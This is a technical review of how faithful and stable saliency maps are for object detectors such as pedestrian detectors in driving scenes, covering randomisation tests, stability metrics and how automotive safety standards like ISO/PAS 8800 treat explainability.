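A label test on road images would also need careful design. If the engineer shuffled only the classes, the detector could still learn from the boxes where people and cars are. A faithful map might then keep marking a pedestrian's body, which should not count as a failure. Adding noise to the boxes limits what the detector can learn about position. But changing both kinds of label at once, as in the sonar test, makes it impossible to tell which change affected the map.

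### How much depends on the detector

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. At first sight, their scores fit this. The three detectors average 7, 5 and 3, while the methods average 4.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 5.7 for Integrated Gradients, with or without smoothing.

However, these averages depend on a few judgments. SSD's two-point gap to EfficientDet comes entirely from the edge criterion. If 8 of the 15 SSD maps looked like edge maps, SSD would score 5, and if 7 did, it would score 7. The paper reports no measure of agreement between raters, so it's unclear whether another team would give the same scores. For Faster R-CNN, the choice of method changes the score by four points, more than the gap between EfficientDet and SSD.

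The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the detector from that of the method. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none, so the two methods give practically the same map for EfficientDet. Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradients pass this kind of test and Guided Backpropagation fails it. EfficientDet's advantage over SSD in this column may therefore reflect the difference in method. This can't explain the same gap under Integrated Gradients, so the detector probably has some effect too.

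It is also unclear which property of the detector is responsible. The three networks differ in their backbones, activation functions and number of stages, and the Faster R-CNN came from a different software library. Accuracy doesn't seem to be the reason, since Faster R-CNN had the highest reported precision of the three, though on different test images. The paper concludes that only EfficientDet passes both tests, but SSD was the only detector given the label test. The study covers only three designs, all from 2020 or earlier. It supports the researchers' recommendation to test each combination of detector and method, but its results aren't enough to predict which current detectors will have trustworthy maps.

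### Objections to the tests

The dispute began over whether to keep the signs of attribution values when comparing maps. An early workshop paper by Adebayo's team, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that networks with random weights gave explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly replied in *A Note about* (2018) that Integrated Gradients, which they co-invented, passes the test if the signs are kept. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs.

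Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object more broadly, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, that the choice of task can make a good method fail the test. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network should rely on it, and a network with random weights may also respond to it. The two maps then look alike even if the saliency method depends fully on the weights.

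Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task $t$ determines both what the trained network $M_t$ has learned and which images $x$ the test uses. To isolate the effect of the network on the map $S$, they compare $M_t$ with a random network $M'$ over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Each task's weight is the probability that the image belongs to it. The original test is the special case with only natural tasks.

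They then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, each picture combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group of classes determined the label. The trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both halves. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test.

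This shows that Guided Backpropagation isn't independent of the network, but it doesn't restore confidence in the method's maps of ordinary photographs. If a random detector also produces a clean outline of the pedestrian at the crossing, the engineer can't use the outline to learn what the detector has learned, whatever the method does on specially built images. Yona and Greenfeld didn't examine the label test. They accept that a useful method must depend on the network, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from mediocre ones.

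In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the weight test with a deletion test that blurs the most salient regions. Guided Backpropagation did badly on the weight test but clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the blurring test. The detector results conflict in a similar way. On Faster R-CNN, unsmoothed Guided Backpropagation came first in the DExT team's deletion and insertion tests and unsmoothed Integrated Gradients came last, but the randomisation scores reversed their order.

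Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict:

- **SSIM rewards noise.** Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so they look maximally different and get a perfect score. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass.
- **Scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact.** If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of road, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the patch dark both times. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equally many strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are ten times larger. By their theorem, the weak group outweighs a positive contribution from the strong group with a probability of about 3% at most.

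Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the second problem. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores stayed largely the same. Its maps did too, as they should when the scores barely change. Many detectors have similar backbones, so a partly randomised detector may still work much as before.

They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. Adebayo and colleagues' own results support this. They count Grad-CAM as passing, but by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of Guided Backpropagation did.

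*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the randomisation test. One averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient methods did worse on this version because there was less noise to raise their scores, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods on a VGG-16 classifier shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

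The other repair randomises the whole network and drops the similarity score. It measures how much the map's complexity $\xi$, the entropy of a histogram of its values, rises from the original map $e$ to the randomised one $\hat{e}$:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

An entropy that rises from 2 to 3 gives a score of 0.5. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of classifier and dataset, and none was consistently best. The measure may not suit detectors, because a random detector's gradient can still be confined to a small window, which keeps the map simple.

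### D-RISE, ODAM and current detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues ran a weight test on D-RISE and report that the resulting maps were unintelligible, as they should be. They give no figures, but the result is almost guaranteed, because a detector with random weights is unlikely to produce a confident pedestrian box in the right place under any mask.

Nguyen and colleagues reported a similar result for G-CAME, but none of these tests covers ODAM or a current YOLO or DETR detector. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a transformer classifier. The maps changed substantially, although their similarity to the original maps was higher with one correlation measure than with another.

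ODAM's maps could depend largely on the detector's architecture. In RetinaNet, the gradient stays within a small window of the feature pyramid, whatever the weights are. If an engineer randomises only the head, the window and the feature maps beneath it don't change, so the saliency map may still be brightest on the right pedestrian. The engineer could check this by comparing the share of saliency inside the person's box before and after randomisation. If that share hardly fell, ODAM's good localisation would come mostly from the position of the window.

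A saliency method could pass this test too easily on DETR, for the opposite reason. DETR's object queries are learned, so randomising them destroys the link between a query and the pedestrian. The map would probably change a lot even if the method were poor.

Deletion tests are an alternative to the similarity scores. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found that maps from a completely randomised ResNet-34 classifier scored considerably worse on these tests than maps from the trained one, but still slightly better than random noise. The network's architecture alone therefore accounted for part of the score. An engineer could compute ODAM maps from a randomised copy of the detector and use them to order the pixels in a deletion test of the trained detector. This would be a stricter baseline than a random order because it includes what the architecture contributes without learning.

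## Stability under small image changes, across frames and after retraining

A saliency map can depend on what the detector has learned and still be too erratic to use. Suppose an engineer computes a map for the pedestrian at the crossing, adds noise too faint to see, and computes the map again. The detector reports the same box with nearly the same score, but the map's bright patch has moved from the pedestrian's head to the crossing's stripes, so the engineer has two different explanations for what looks like the same decision.

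The map can also change when the next video frame arrives, when the manufacturer retrains the detector, or when the engineer picks another layer or smoothing width. Each case needs its own test. Faint noise leaves the scene and the detector unchanged, so the map should hardly change. The next frame changes the scene slightly. Retraining with another seed (the number that sets the random starting weights) produces a different detector, which may rely on different evidence. Picking another layer or smoothing width changes only the explanation.

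### Measuring the change

Suppose a simplified map has one value for each of five regions:

| Region | Original map | Map after adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trunk | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Legs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stripes | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Road | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The local Lipschitz ratio divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

$$L = \max_{\delta}\frac{\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

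$E(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $\delta$ is the noise, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If the noise changed the brightness of each region by 0.02, the image changed by 0.045. The map changed by 0.71, so the ratio for this noisy copy is about 16. The engineer would try many copies and keep the highest ratio.

Doubling all the values in both maps doubles the ratio, so comparing methods requires a common scale for their maps. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) instead proposes a bounded score, where 1 means small random noise leaves the explanation unchanged and values near 0 mean the noise changes it a lot.

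Rank correlation looks only at the order of the regions. With $d_i$ for the difference between a region's two ranks and $n$ for the number of regions, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The head drops from second place to fourth and the stripes rise from fourth to second, which gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The value ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders.

Another option is to measure the overlap between the brightest parts of the two maps, usually the top 10% of pixels. In this example, the two brightest regions are the trunk and head before the noise is added and the trunk and stripes afterwards, so the overlap is 50%. This is close to chance, because two random pairs out of five regions overlap by 40% on average. For the top 10% of pixels, the overlap expected by chance is 10%.

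| What changes | Suitable measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | Local Lipschitz ratio | Put the maps on a common scale |
| Video frame | Rank correlation | Align the pedestrian's boxes first |
| Training seed | Overlap of the top 10% of pixels | Compare with the overlap between noisy copies for one detector |
| Layer or smoothing width | Rank correlation | Enlarge the maps to the same size |

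Rank correlation and overlap work badly on a whole driving frame. If a pedestrian covers 0.3% of the frame, the order of faint background pixels dominates the correlation, and the top 10% of pixels, used to measure overlap, cover an area more than 30 times the size of the pedestrian. Cropping the image around the pedestrian makes both measures more meaningful but removes distant context.

### Why gradients jump when the score barely moves

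Networks with ReLUs are piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, the score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. When a ReLU switches, the gradient can jump even though the score changes continuously.

In the earlier example, the score is the smaller of a head activation and a leg activation. If the head activation is 3.01 and the leg activation is 3.00, the gradient is 1 for the legs and 0 for the head. Noise that raises the leg activation to 3.02 raises the score only to 3.01, but the gradient becomes 0 for the legs and 1 for the head, so the whole map switches from the legs to the head.

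Saturation has a similar effect. Between $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$, the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ changes by only 0.01, while its gradient drops from 1 to 0. If $x$ measures how much a region looks like a head, the head disappears from the map just as the evidence for it becomes strong.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analysed how far a gradient map can move in a one-layer network $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and they derive the limit

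$$\|E(x')-E(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|$$

$H''$ describes how sharply the activation function bends, and $\sup$ is its largest size. A gently curved function therefore gives a steadier map. A ReLU has a kink where the curvature is unbounded, so the formula sets no limit for ReLU.

The model also can't explain a bright patch that moves, because a one-layer gradient always has the pattern $w$. Noise can make the map stronger, weaker or blank, but it can't shift the emphasis from the head to the stripes. Such a shift requires several units that switch separately, as in real networks.

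Integrated Gradients reduces these jumps by averaging gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. Suppose a ReLU's input is −1 for the baseline and −0.01 for the image, and noise raises the image's value to 0.01. The plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1, while the average along the path rises only from 0 to about 0.01.

In detectors, noise can also change the saliency map by changing which candidate survives non-maximum suppression (NMS), a step that classifiers don't have. If two candidates for the same pedestrian have almost identical boxes and score 0.915 and 0.914, a small change in the image can reverse their ranking. The list of detections then looks the same, but the gradient starts from a different cell, anchor or pyramid level.

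A tiny change in proposal size can also make Faster R-CNN switch levels. With a feature pyramid and the usual settings, it moves to a coarser level when the square root of the proposal's area reaches 112 pixels. A proposal crosses this limit when it grows from 70 by 179 pixels to 71 by 179. In DETR, a different object query may produce the pedestrian's detection.

An engineer can separate these causes by recording which candidate produced each detection. If a given candidate's map stays steady across the noisy copies, the instability comes from the switch between candidates. Computing both candidates' maps would then show how much their evidence differs.

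### Judging the map against the detection

A method that always marked the centre of the image would get a perfect result on every measure above, with a Lipschitz ratio of 0, a rank correlation of 1 and complete overlap of the top pixels, but it would reveal nothing about the detector. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for a classifier that flags AI-generated photographs. On a measure of the largest change in the map under small noise, constant maps scored a perfect 0.00. Three gradient methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, and the noise reordered the pixels in their maps almost arbitrarily.

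Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was the most stable method measured, with a correlation of about 0.99. This stability alone could not predict its results in deletion tests, which varied with the classifier. It had no clear advantage over a random map on one version of the classifier and ranked third among the methods on another.

The opposite problem arises when the detector itself is unstable. If faint noise lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.9 to 0.3 because the detector has stopped responding to the stripes, a faithful map should lose its bright patch there. A map that looks the same before and after would hide the reason for the drop, so engineers need to judge the map's stability together with the detection's.

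| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection stays the same | Good sign, but a constant map would do this too | Unstable method, or the detector reached the same result from other evidence |
| Detection changes | The map may be missing the cause | Expected if the evidence moved |

An unchanged map can be correct even when the score falls. If all the evidence weakens by half, its distribution stays the same, and rescaling hides the loss. The engineer should therefore also check the values before rescaling.

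A model can also be unstable even when its output changes little on average. Kuturin and colleagues compressed 3,000 photographs in eight ways. The classifier's probability moved by 0.0001 for the median image, but for 33% of the images it crossed the decision threshold under at least one kind of compression. An accident investigator who works from compressed video faces the same risk, since the detector in the vehicle processed the uncompressed frame.

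One way to take the output into account is relative output stability, which Bhusal and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(E(x)-E(x')\big)/E(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon\big)}$$

The numerator divides each pixel's change by its original value, $z$ is the list of raw class scores, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula considers only altered images $x'$ that keep the same predicted class, and a lower result means a more stable map.

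Both divisions can mislead. A nearly irrelevant pixel that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 adds a relative change of 2, while an important one that falls from 1.0 to 0.5 adds only 0.5. The score can also get worse when the map and the class scores both change less. If the relative change in the map falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and the change in the class scores falls from 0.1 to 0.04, their ratio rises from 2 to 2.5.

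For a detector, it would be clearer to group image pairs by what happened to the detection. In one group, the same candidate survives, its box hardly moves and its raw score changes by less than a small limit. Large map changes in this group are worth investigating. The engineer can cover the head or the stripes in each image to see whether the detector's reliance on them also changed.

### Maps that someone has changed on purpose

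Random noise doesn't show how much a small image change can alter the saliency map in the worst case. If the map is most sensitive to change in one direction, random noise lies almost entirely in other directions. A 1,280 by 720 colour image has about 2.8 million values, so typically only about 1/1,660 of the noise's length lies along any one direction. A deliberate change of the same size could lie entirely along the most sensitive one.

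*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, cited by Bhusal and colleagues, showed in 2019 that small image changes can alter an image classifier's map while its answer stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues, cited by Poolpol and colleagues, altered maps with image changes that people couldn't see. The title of their paper, *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, points to the same cause as the curvature formula. Where a network's output bends sharply, a small step leads to a very different gradient. Heo, Joo and Moon manipulated the model instead of the image.

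Attackers of object detectors usually have other aims. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) lists removing detections, changing their labels and adding false ones. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022), attacks on the objectness score did much more damage than attacks on the class or the box position. The researchers then trained detectors on altered images, taking objectness into account, which made the detections much more robust on two sets of traffic images. This result doesn't show that the saliency maps also became more stable.

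Changing a saliency map while leaving the detection intact poses a risk in later review, since someone who wants to cause a collision has little reason to do it. A supplier could submit a network whose maps make its decisions look sounder than they are, or a party to a dispute could alter a recorded frame. An assessor can make this harder by specifying the network version and the images in advance and by covering regions of the image as an independent check on the maps.

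Maps may also help reveal an attack on the detections. *Out-of-the-box* describes earlier work in which the concentration and entropy of Grad-CAM maps distinguished attacked images from clean ones. This defence works only if the maps change under attack, so it would be useless with a method that kept them constant. It could also fail against an attacker who controls both the map and the prediction.

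### Following a pedestrian through a video

Consecutive frames are a more natural test than artificial noise, but the pedestrian's image changes between them. At 50 km/h and 10 frames per second, a car travels about 1.4 metres per frame. From one frame to the next, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead grows from 85 to 91 pixels in the image, so the map should change even if the detector relies on the same body parts.

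The engineer can correct for this by cropping to the pedestrian's box plus a margin and resizing the crops to the same size before comparing the maps. Objects behind or beside the person may still be misaligned. The stripes, for example, move relative to the box when someone walks across them, so it is better to outline them in each frame and track their share of the saliency separately. The test makes sense only for freshly computed maps, because maps that IncX carries from one frame to the next would pass it by construction.

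In the bachelor's thesis *Explainable Object Detectors for Autonomous Driving*, Koča (2024) followed pedestrians through KITTI driving videos. He used D-RISE to produce saliency maps for a Faster R-CNN detector with a feature pyramid. After removing uncertain, hidden, cut-off and distant cases, he had 6,303 detections of 150 people. A separate program located their joints, and he measured how much saliency lay around each joint.

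At most distances, the maps emphasised the hips and lower body. Within about 6 metres, the emphasis tended to shift to the head, neck and shoulders. Many people at this range had their feet or lower legs outside the picture, despite the earlier filtering. But the shift also occurred for some people whose legs were visible, and it didn't occur for some whose legs were partly outside the picture. Koča masked only the area around each box, so the maps couldn't show whether the detector relied on parts of the scene farther away.

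The detector may use different body parts as a person approaches, so a low correlation between maps at 20 metres and 5 metres would not prove that the saliency method is unstable. A sudden change between neighbouring frames is more suspicious. Koča found frame-by-frame analysis unsuitable for finding general patterns because the detector processes each image on its own and people's poses and distances differ. Separate processing helps a stability test, however, because any change in the detector's evidence must come from the new image.

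D-RISE maps also vary between runs on the same frame because the method uses random masks. Koča calculated the standard deviation at each pixel over ten runs, averaged the results, and found that using more masks reduced the variation. The engineer needs to know how much maps vary between runs before comparing frames. If maps from two runs on one frame correlate at 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 between maps from two frames is no evidence of a change. Plain gradients have no such randomness, but SmoothGrad does unless the engineer reuses the same noise.

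### Retraining, pruning and adversarial training

Two detectors trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still use different evidence. One might find pedestrians by their heads and the other by their legs. Their maps should then differ, because the same map would be wrong about at least one of them.

Swapping two detectors' maps in a deletion test can show whether the difference between the maps reflects a difference between the detectors. Suppose that, on detector B, B's own map for a pedestrian gives a deletion area of 0.10 and detector A's map gives 0.25. Lower is better, so A's map is a worse guide to B, which suggests that the two detectors rely on different regions. If both maps gave 0.10, the difference between them would matter less to B's output. Running the test in both directions on many pedestrians would also show whether either detector is easier to disrupt.

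Adversarial training changes the training images instead of the seed. Each step searches for the small alterations that most increase the network's error, then trains the network on the altered images. Bhusal and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on three image datasets. They also tested adding a block to the network that blurs its early feature maps. The table gives their results for plain gradient maps.

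| Images | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ROS (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Under random noise, the maps of adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure, as measured by SSIM, and blurring improved this further. However, adversarial training worsened relative output stability, and blurring recovered only part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training trades one kind of stability for the other.

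The measures themselves may produce some of this trade-off. Adversarial training also concentrated the saliency on fewer pixels, most clearly on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The additional near-zero pixels can inflate the relative changes in ROS. They can also raise SSIM, because its small constants make two nearly empty patches score as similar. Comparing only the brightest pixels would help separate a real change in stability from the effect of emptier maps.

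The loss of accuracy matters more for a vehicle. Few manufacturers would accept a detector that misses more pedestrians in exchange for steadier maps. These networks were small classifiers, so the loss for a modern detector could be quite different.

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training and pruning on classifiers trained on American (LISA) and German (GTSRB) traffic signs. Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights or whole filters, and they removed about 10% to 20% of the weights. They expected this to make gradients smaller and the maps therefore steadier. They measured how concentrated and faithful the maps were, but did not measure their stability.

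A map's stability depends on how quickly the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the expected link between small gradients and stable maps is doubtful. For example, a linear score with large weights has a large gradient that is the same for every image, so its map is perfectly stable.

Pruning after training barely changed how concentrated the maps were, although Suwal and colleagues found them visually clearer. Adversarial training made the maps slightly less concentrated on LISA and slightly more so on GTSRB, so its effect on sharpness in other image collections may not carry over to road signs. On LISA, removing the most salient pixels usually reduced accuracy faster in the pruned networks, which Suwal and colleagues take as a sign of more faithful maps. Accuracy could also fall faster because pruned networks are easier to disrupt. Removing pixels in random order from each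 network would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Pruning can also damage a map without affecting the output. Suwal and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tan in which removing the least important neurons left the predictions unchanged but could make the explanations collapse. Manufacturers often compress a detector before installing it in a vehicle, so maps from the uncompressed version may not apply to the installed one.

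There is little direct evidence about stability in object detectors. Bhusal et al. and Kuturin et al. measured stability on image classifiers, and Suwal et al. didn't measure it. Koča studied a real pedestrian detector, but used a masking method and didn't score the similarity between frames. None of these results shows how stable an ODAM or Grad-CAM map is for one pedestrian in a current detector.

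### Changing the layer or the smoothing

Changing the layer or smoothing width is the easiest of these tests to run, because it requires neither new images nor a new detector. Maps from different layers can still differ for good reasons, since a map from the backbone can show distant stripes that a map from RetinaNet's pyramid can't. The engineer should compare the two maps only inside the region that both can mark, and treat the rest as additional information from the backbone.

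Smoothing is more arbitrary. For the earlier example of two neighbouring pedestrians with equal activations, the table shows how the second pedestrian's brightness on the first one's map depends on the smoothing. The first pedestrian's brightness is rescaled to 1.

| Smoothing | Gradient at first pedestrian | Gradient at second pedestrian | Second pedestrian's brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
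| Narrow | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Wide | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The detector didn't change, so the range from 0 to 0.50 comes entirely from the engineer's choice. Rank correlation wouldn't reveal the difference between the narrow and wide versions, because the first pedestrian stays brighter in both. An engineer interested in the crossing stripes should therefore report their share of the saliency at several reasonable widths. If it varies from 5% to 40%, the engineer can't tell from the map how much the stripes mattered, and covering them in the image would be a better test.

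## What automotive safety standards ask of an explanation

If a manufacturer included saliency maps from a pedestrian detector in its safety case, the assessor would judge them against a group of standards, most of them from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers dangers caused by systems that work as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to artificial intelligence and lists explainability among the properties that matter for safety.

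### How the standards divide the work

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with hazards that arise when a component fails or contains a mistake. It covers, for example, a memory fault that flips one bit in a detector's weights and causes pedestrians to vanish from the list of detections. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers start by rating each hazardous event on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well people could still control it. These ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be.

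If the same detector misses a pedestrian because it learned to rely on crossing stripes, nothing is broken, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a functional insufficiency is either a performance limit or a gap in the specification, and that it can become hazardous under a triggering condition. Relying on stripes is a performance limit, and a road without markings is a triggering condition. A missing requirement to detect people away from crossings would be a gap in the specification. Saliency maps are most useful for this kind of problem because they may reveal a functional insufficiency before it causes an accident.

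ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less consensus than a full International Standard. Skoglund and colleagues show that it can apply to only part of a detector. The trained network falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code that processes the network's input or output stays under ISO 26262.

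Non-maximum suppression (NMS) would usually count as ordinary code. But when it deletes a half-hidden pedestrian's box, it is working as designed, so the problem is a functional insufficiency and ISO 21448 applies too. An engineer who explains a missed pedestrian by tracing a lost candidate box may therefore need all three documents.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that the AI work starts only after engineers have analysed the safety of the whole system and written requirements for it. Engineers should therefore already know which failures to detect a pedestrian would be hazardous before anyone computes a saliency map.

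Three related documents cover neighbouring ground:

- **AMLAS** is guidance from the University of York, published in 2021, on building a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. The York team has since written a journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025).
- **ISO/IEC TR 5469** appeared in January 2024 and gives guidance on the functional safety of AI in any industry. Mickle and Nelson (2025), in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a training webinar, expect ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace it. Work on the successor's application examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, became a registered project in May 2024.
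- **ISO/TS 5083**, or ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of vehicles at automation levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving under defined conditions. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such vehicles.

### Requirements and background text in ISO/PAS 8800

The normative text in a standard sets requirements, usually with the word "shall", that a project must meet to claim conformity. The informative text gives background and examples. Mickle and Nelson list Clauses 7 to 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 as normative, and ISO marks all eight annexes as informative.

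Annex D lists explainability as one of twelve safety-related properties, but a listing there doesn't create a requirement. In the annex's table, which Mickle and Nelson reproduce, robustness applies to the model and the system, whereas explainability applies to the process. This suggests that ISO sees explainability mainly as an aid to the people who develop and check a detector, not as something the detector must provide for every frame. Mickle and Nelson add that a project may need safety requirements to deal with weaknesses in any of the twelve properties. A manufacturer should therefore consider explainability, but it could conclude that other evidence is enough.

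Some papers cite the wrong clause of ISO/PAS 8800 for explainability. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams Toward SOTIF-Compliant Perception* (2026) proposes a correlation score for cameras that record changes in brightness, and claims that the score satisfies explainability requirements in 6.3. In ISO's published contents, 6.3 covers how the abstraction layers of three standards correspond, and it is part of a clause on basic concepts that comes before the normative clauses. An assessor who reads that a method meets the explainability requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 should look up the cited clause.

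A passage in Clause 9, which covers how to derive safety requirements, may have more practical effect. According to Mickle and Nelson's summary, 9.5.6 includes requirements for interfaces that make verification easier, with explainability as an example. If a supplier delivers a detector as a sealed program that takes in an image and returns boxes, the manufacturer can use D-RISE and other masking methods but can't compute an ODAM map. ODAM requires the raw scores, the activations and gradients of a suitable layer, and a record of which candidate became each detection. The manufacturer has to ask for access to these before the supplier builds the interface.

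### The cause-and-effect chain

Section 6.7 of ISO/PAS 8800, on errors, faults and causal models, best fits the engineer's worry about the stripes. It describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which leads to an AI error that can spread through the AI system and contribute to a hazard. The table applies this chain to the crossing.

| Link | At the crossing | Evidence that could support it |
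|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A person crosses where the road has no stripes | Recorded scenes with and without markings |
| Functional insufficiency | The detector relies on stripes | Saliency maps, and covering the stripes in the image |
| AI error | The pedestrian is missing from the detections | Comparison with labelled images |
| Effect on the vehicle | The planner doesn't brake | Simulation or a track test |

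A saliency map helps with only one of these links. It can suggest that the detector used the stripes, but it can't show how often people cross unmarked roads or whether radar would have made the vehicle brake anyway.

The map also doesn't show why the detector came to rely on the stripes. Mickle and Nelson name three sources of functional insufficiencies in an AI model: the data, the design and the specification of requirements. The training images might contain too few people away from crossings, the network might be too small to learn a better cue, or the requirements might have left out unmarked roads. The stripes could look equally bright in all three cases, so the engineer also has to examine all three sources.

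### Assurance arguments, safety analysis and operation

Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, the structured case that the AI system is acceptably safe. It includes the categories of evidence and the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. An example from Mickle and Nelson shows why a project needs both targets and arguments. Their target is a probability below $10^{-6}$ per hour that a detector misses a nearby pedestrian twice in a row. By the usual statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence through driving alone would take about 3 million hours without such an event, or more than 340 years for one vehicle driving nonstop.

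Mickle and Nelson therefore combine a measured target with a qualitative one, such as showing that the project has covered enough different types of pedestrian. Saliency maps are qualitative evidence. They could support a claim that the detector relies on people's bodies for all these types, provided the maps have passed faithfulness tests on that detector.

Explanations can also guide the testing in Clause 12. Skoglund and colleagues list seven kinds of test suited to AI, including statistical tests, robustness tests and explainability techniques. They suggest using explainability techniques to find weaknesses or biases in a model. In their case study, on a network that estimates the charge of a car battery, they chose robustness testing with disturbed sensor inputs.

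Clause 13 contains the requirements for safety analysis. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a project to identify the AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies in the cause-and-effect chain. The chain therefore matters for conformity, even though 6.7, which describes it, is not normative.

Skoglund and colleagues write that after a failed test, engineers estimate the risk, look for the root cause and choose a countermeasure. Gradient maps could speed up the search for the cause by helping engineers sort missed pedestrians into groups, such as those whose maps highlight parked cars and those whose maps highlight the road surface. Engineers would then test each suspected cause by changing the images.

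For vehicles already on the road, Clause 14 covers collecting field data, evaluating the risk it reveals, retraining the model and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. This makes record-keeping important for saliency maps, because an accident investigator needs the stored image and the exact version of the network to compute one. After retraining, the old maps describe a detector no longer in use, so the manufacturer has to repeat the tests of both the maps and the detector. Clause 15, on confidence in software tools, may also apply to the program that computes the maps.

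### No named method and no required score

ISO's published contents, scope and introduction for ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention Grad-CAM or any minimum score for faithfulness or stability, and neither do Mickle and Nelson. The full text is unlikely to set a minimum score, because the scope excludes the details of specific AI methods and the introduction says that detailed requirements are impossible given the variety of applications and the pace of development. Priyadershi and colleagues, who worked through the clauses of ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, also note that safety standards describe required outcomes without prescribing methods.

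Each project sets its own numerical targets. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, illustrates this with a stop-sign detector. Engineers first analyse the whole vehicle to decide how many signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They calculate the acceptable probability of missing a sign from the number of signs they expect over that distance. The camera's frame rate, the decision software and the braking distance then determine how many frames need a correct detection.

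None of the three resulting requirements in this example concerns an explanation. The detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, stay within a limit on false detections, and keep its position error to at most 1.2 metres.

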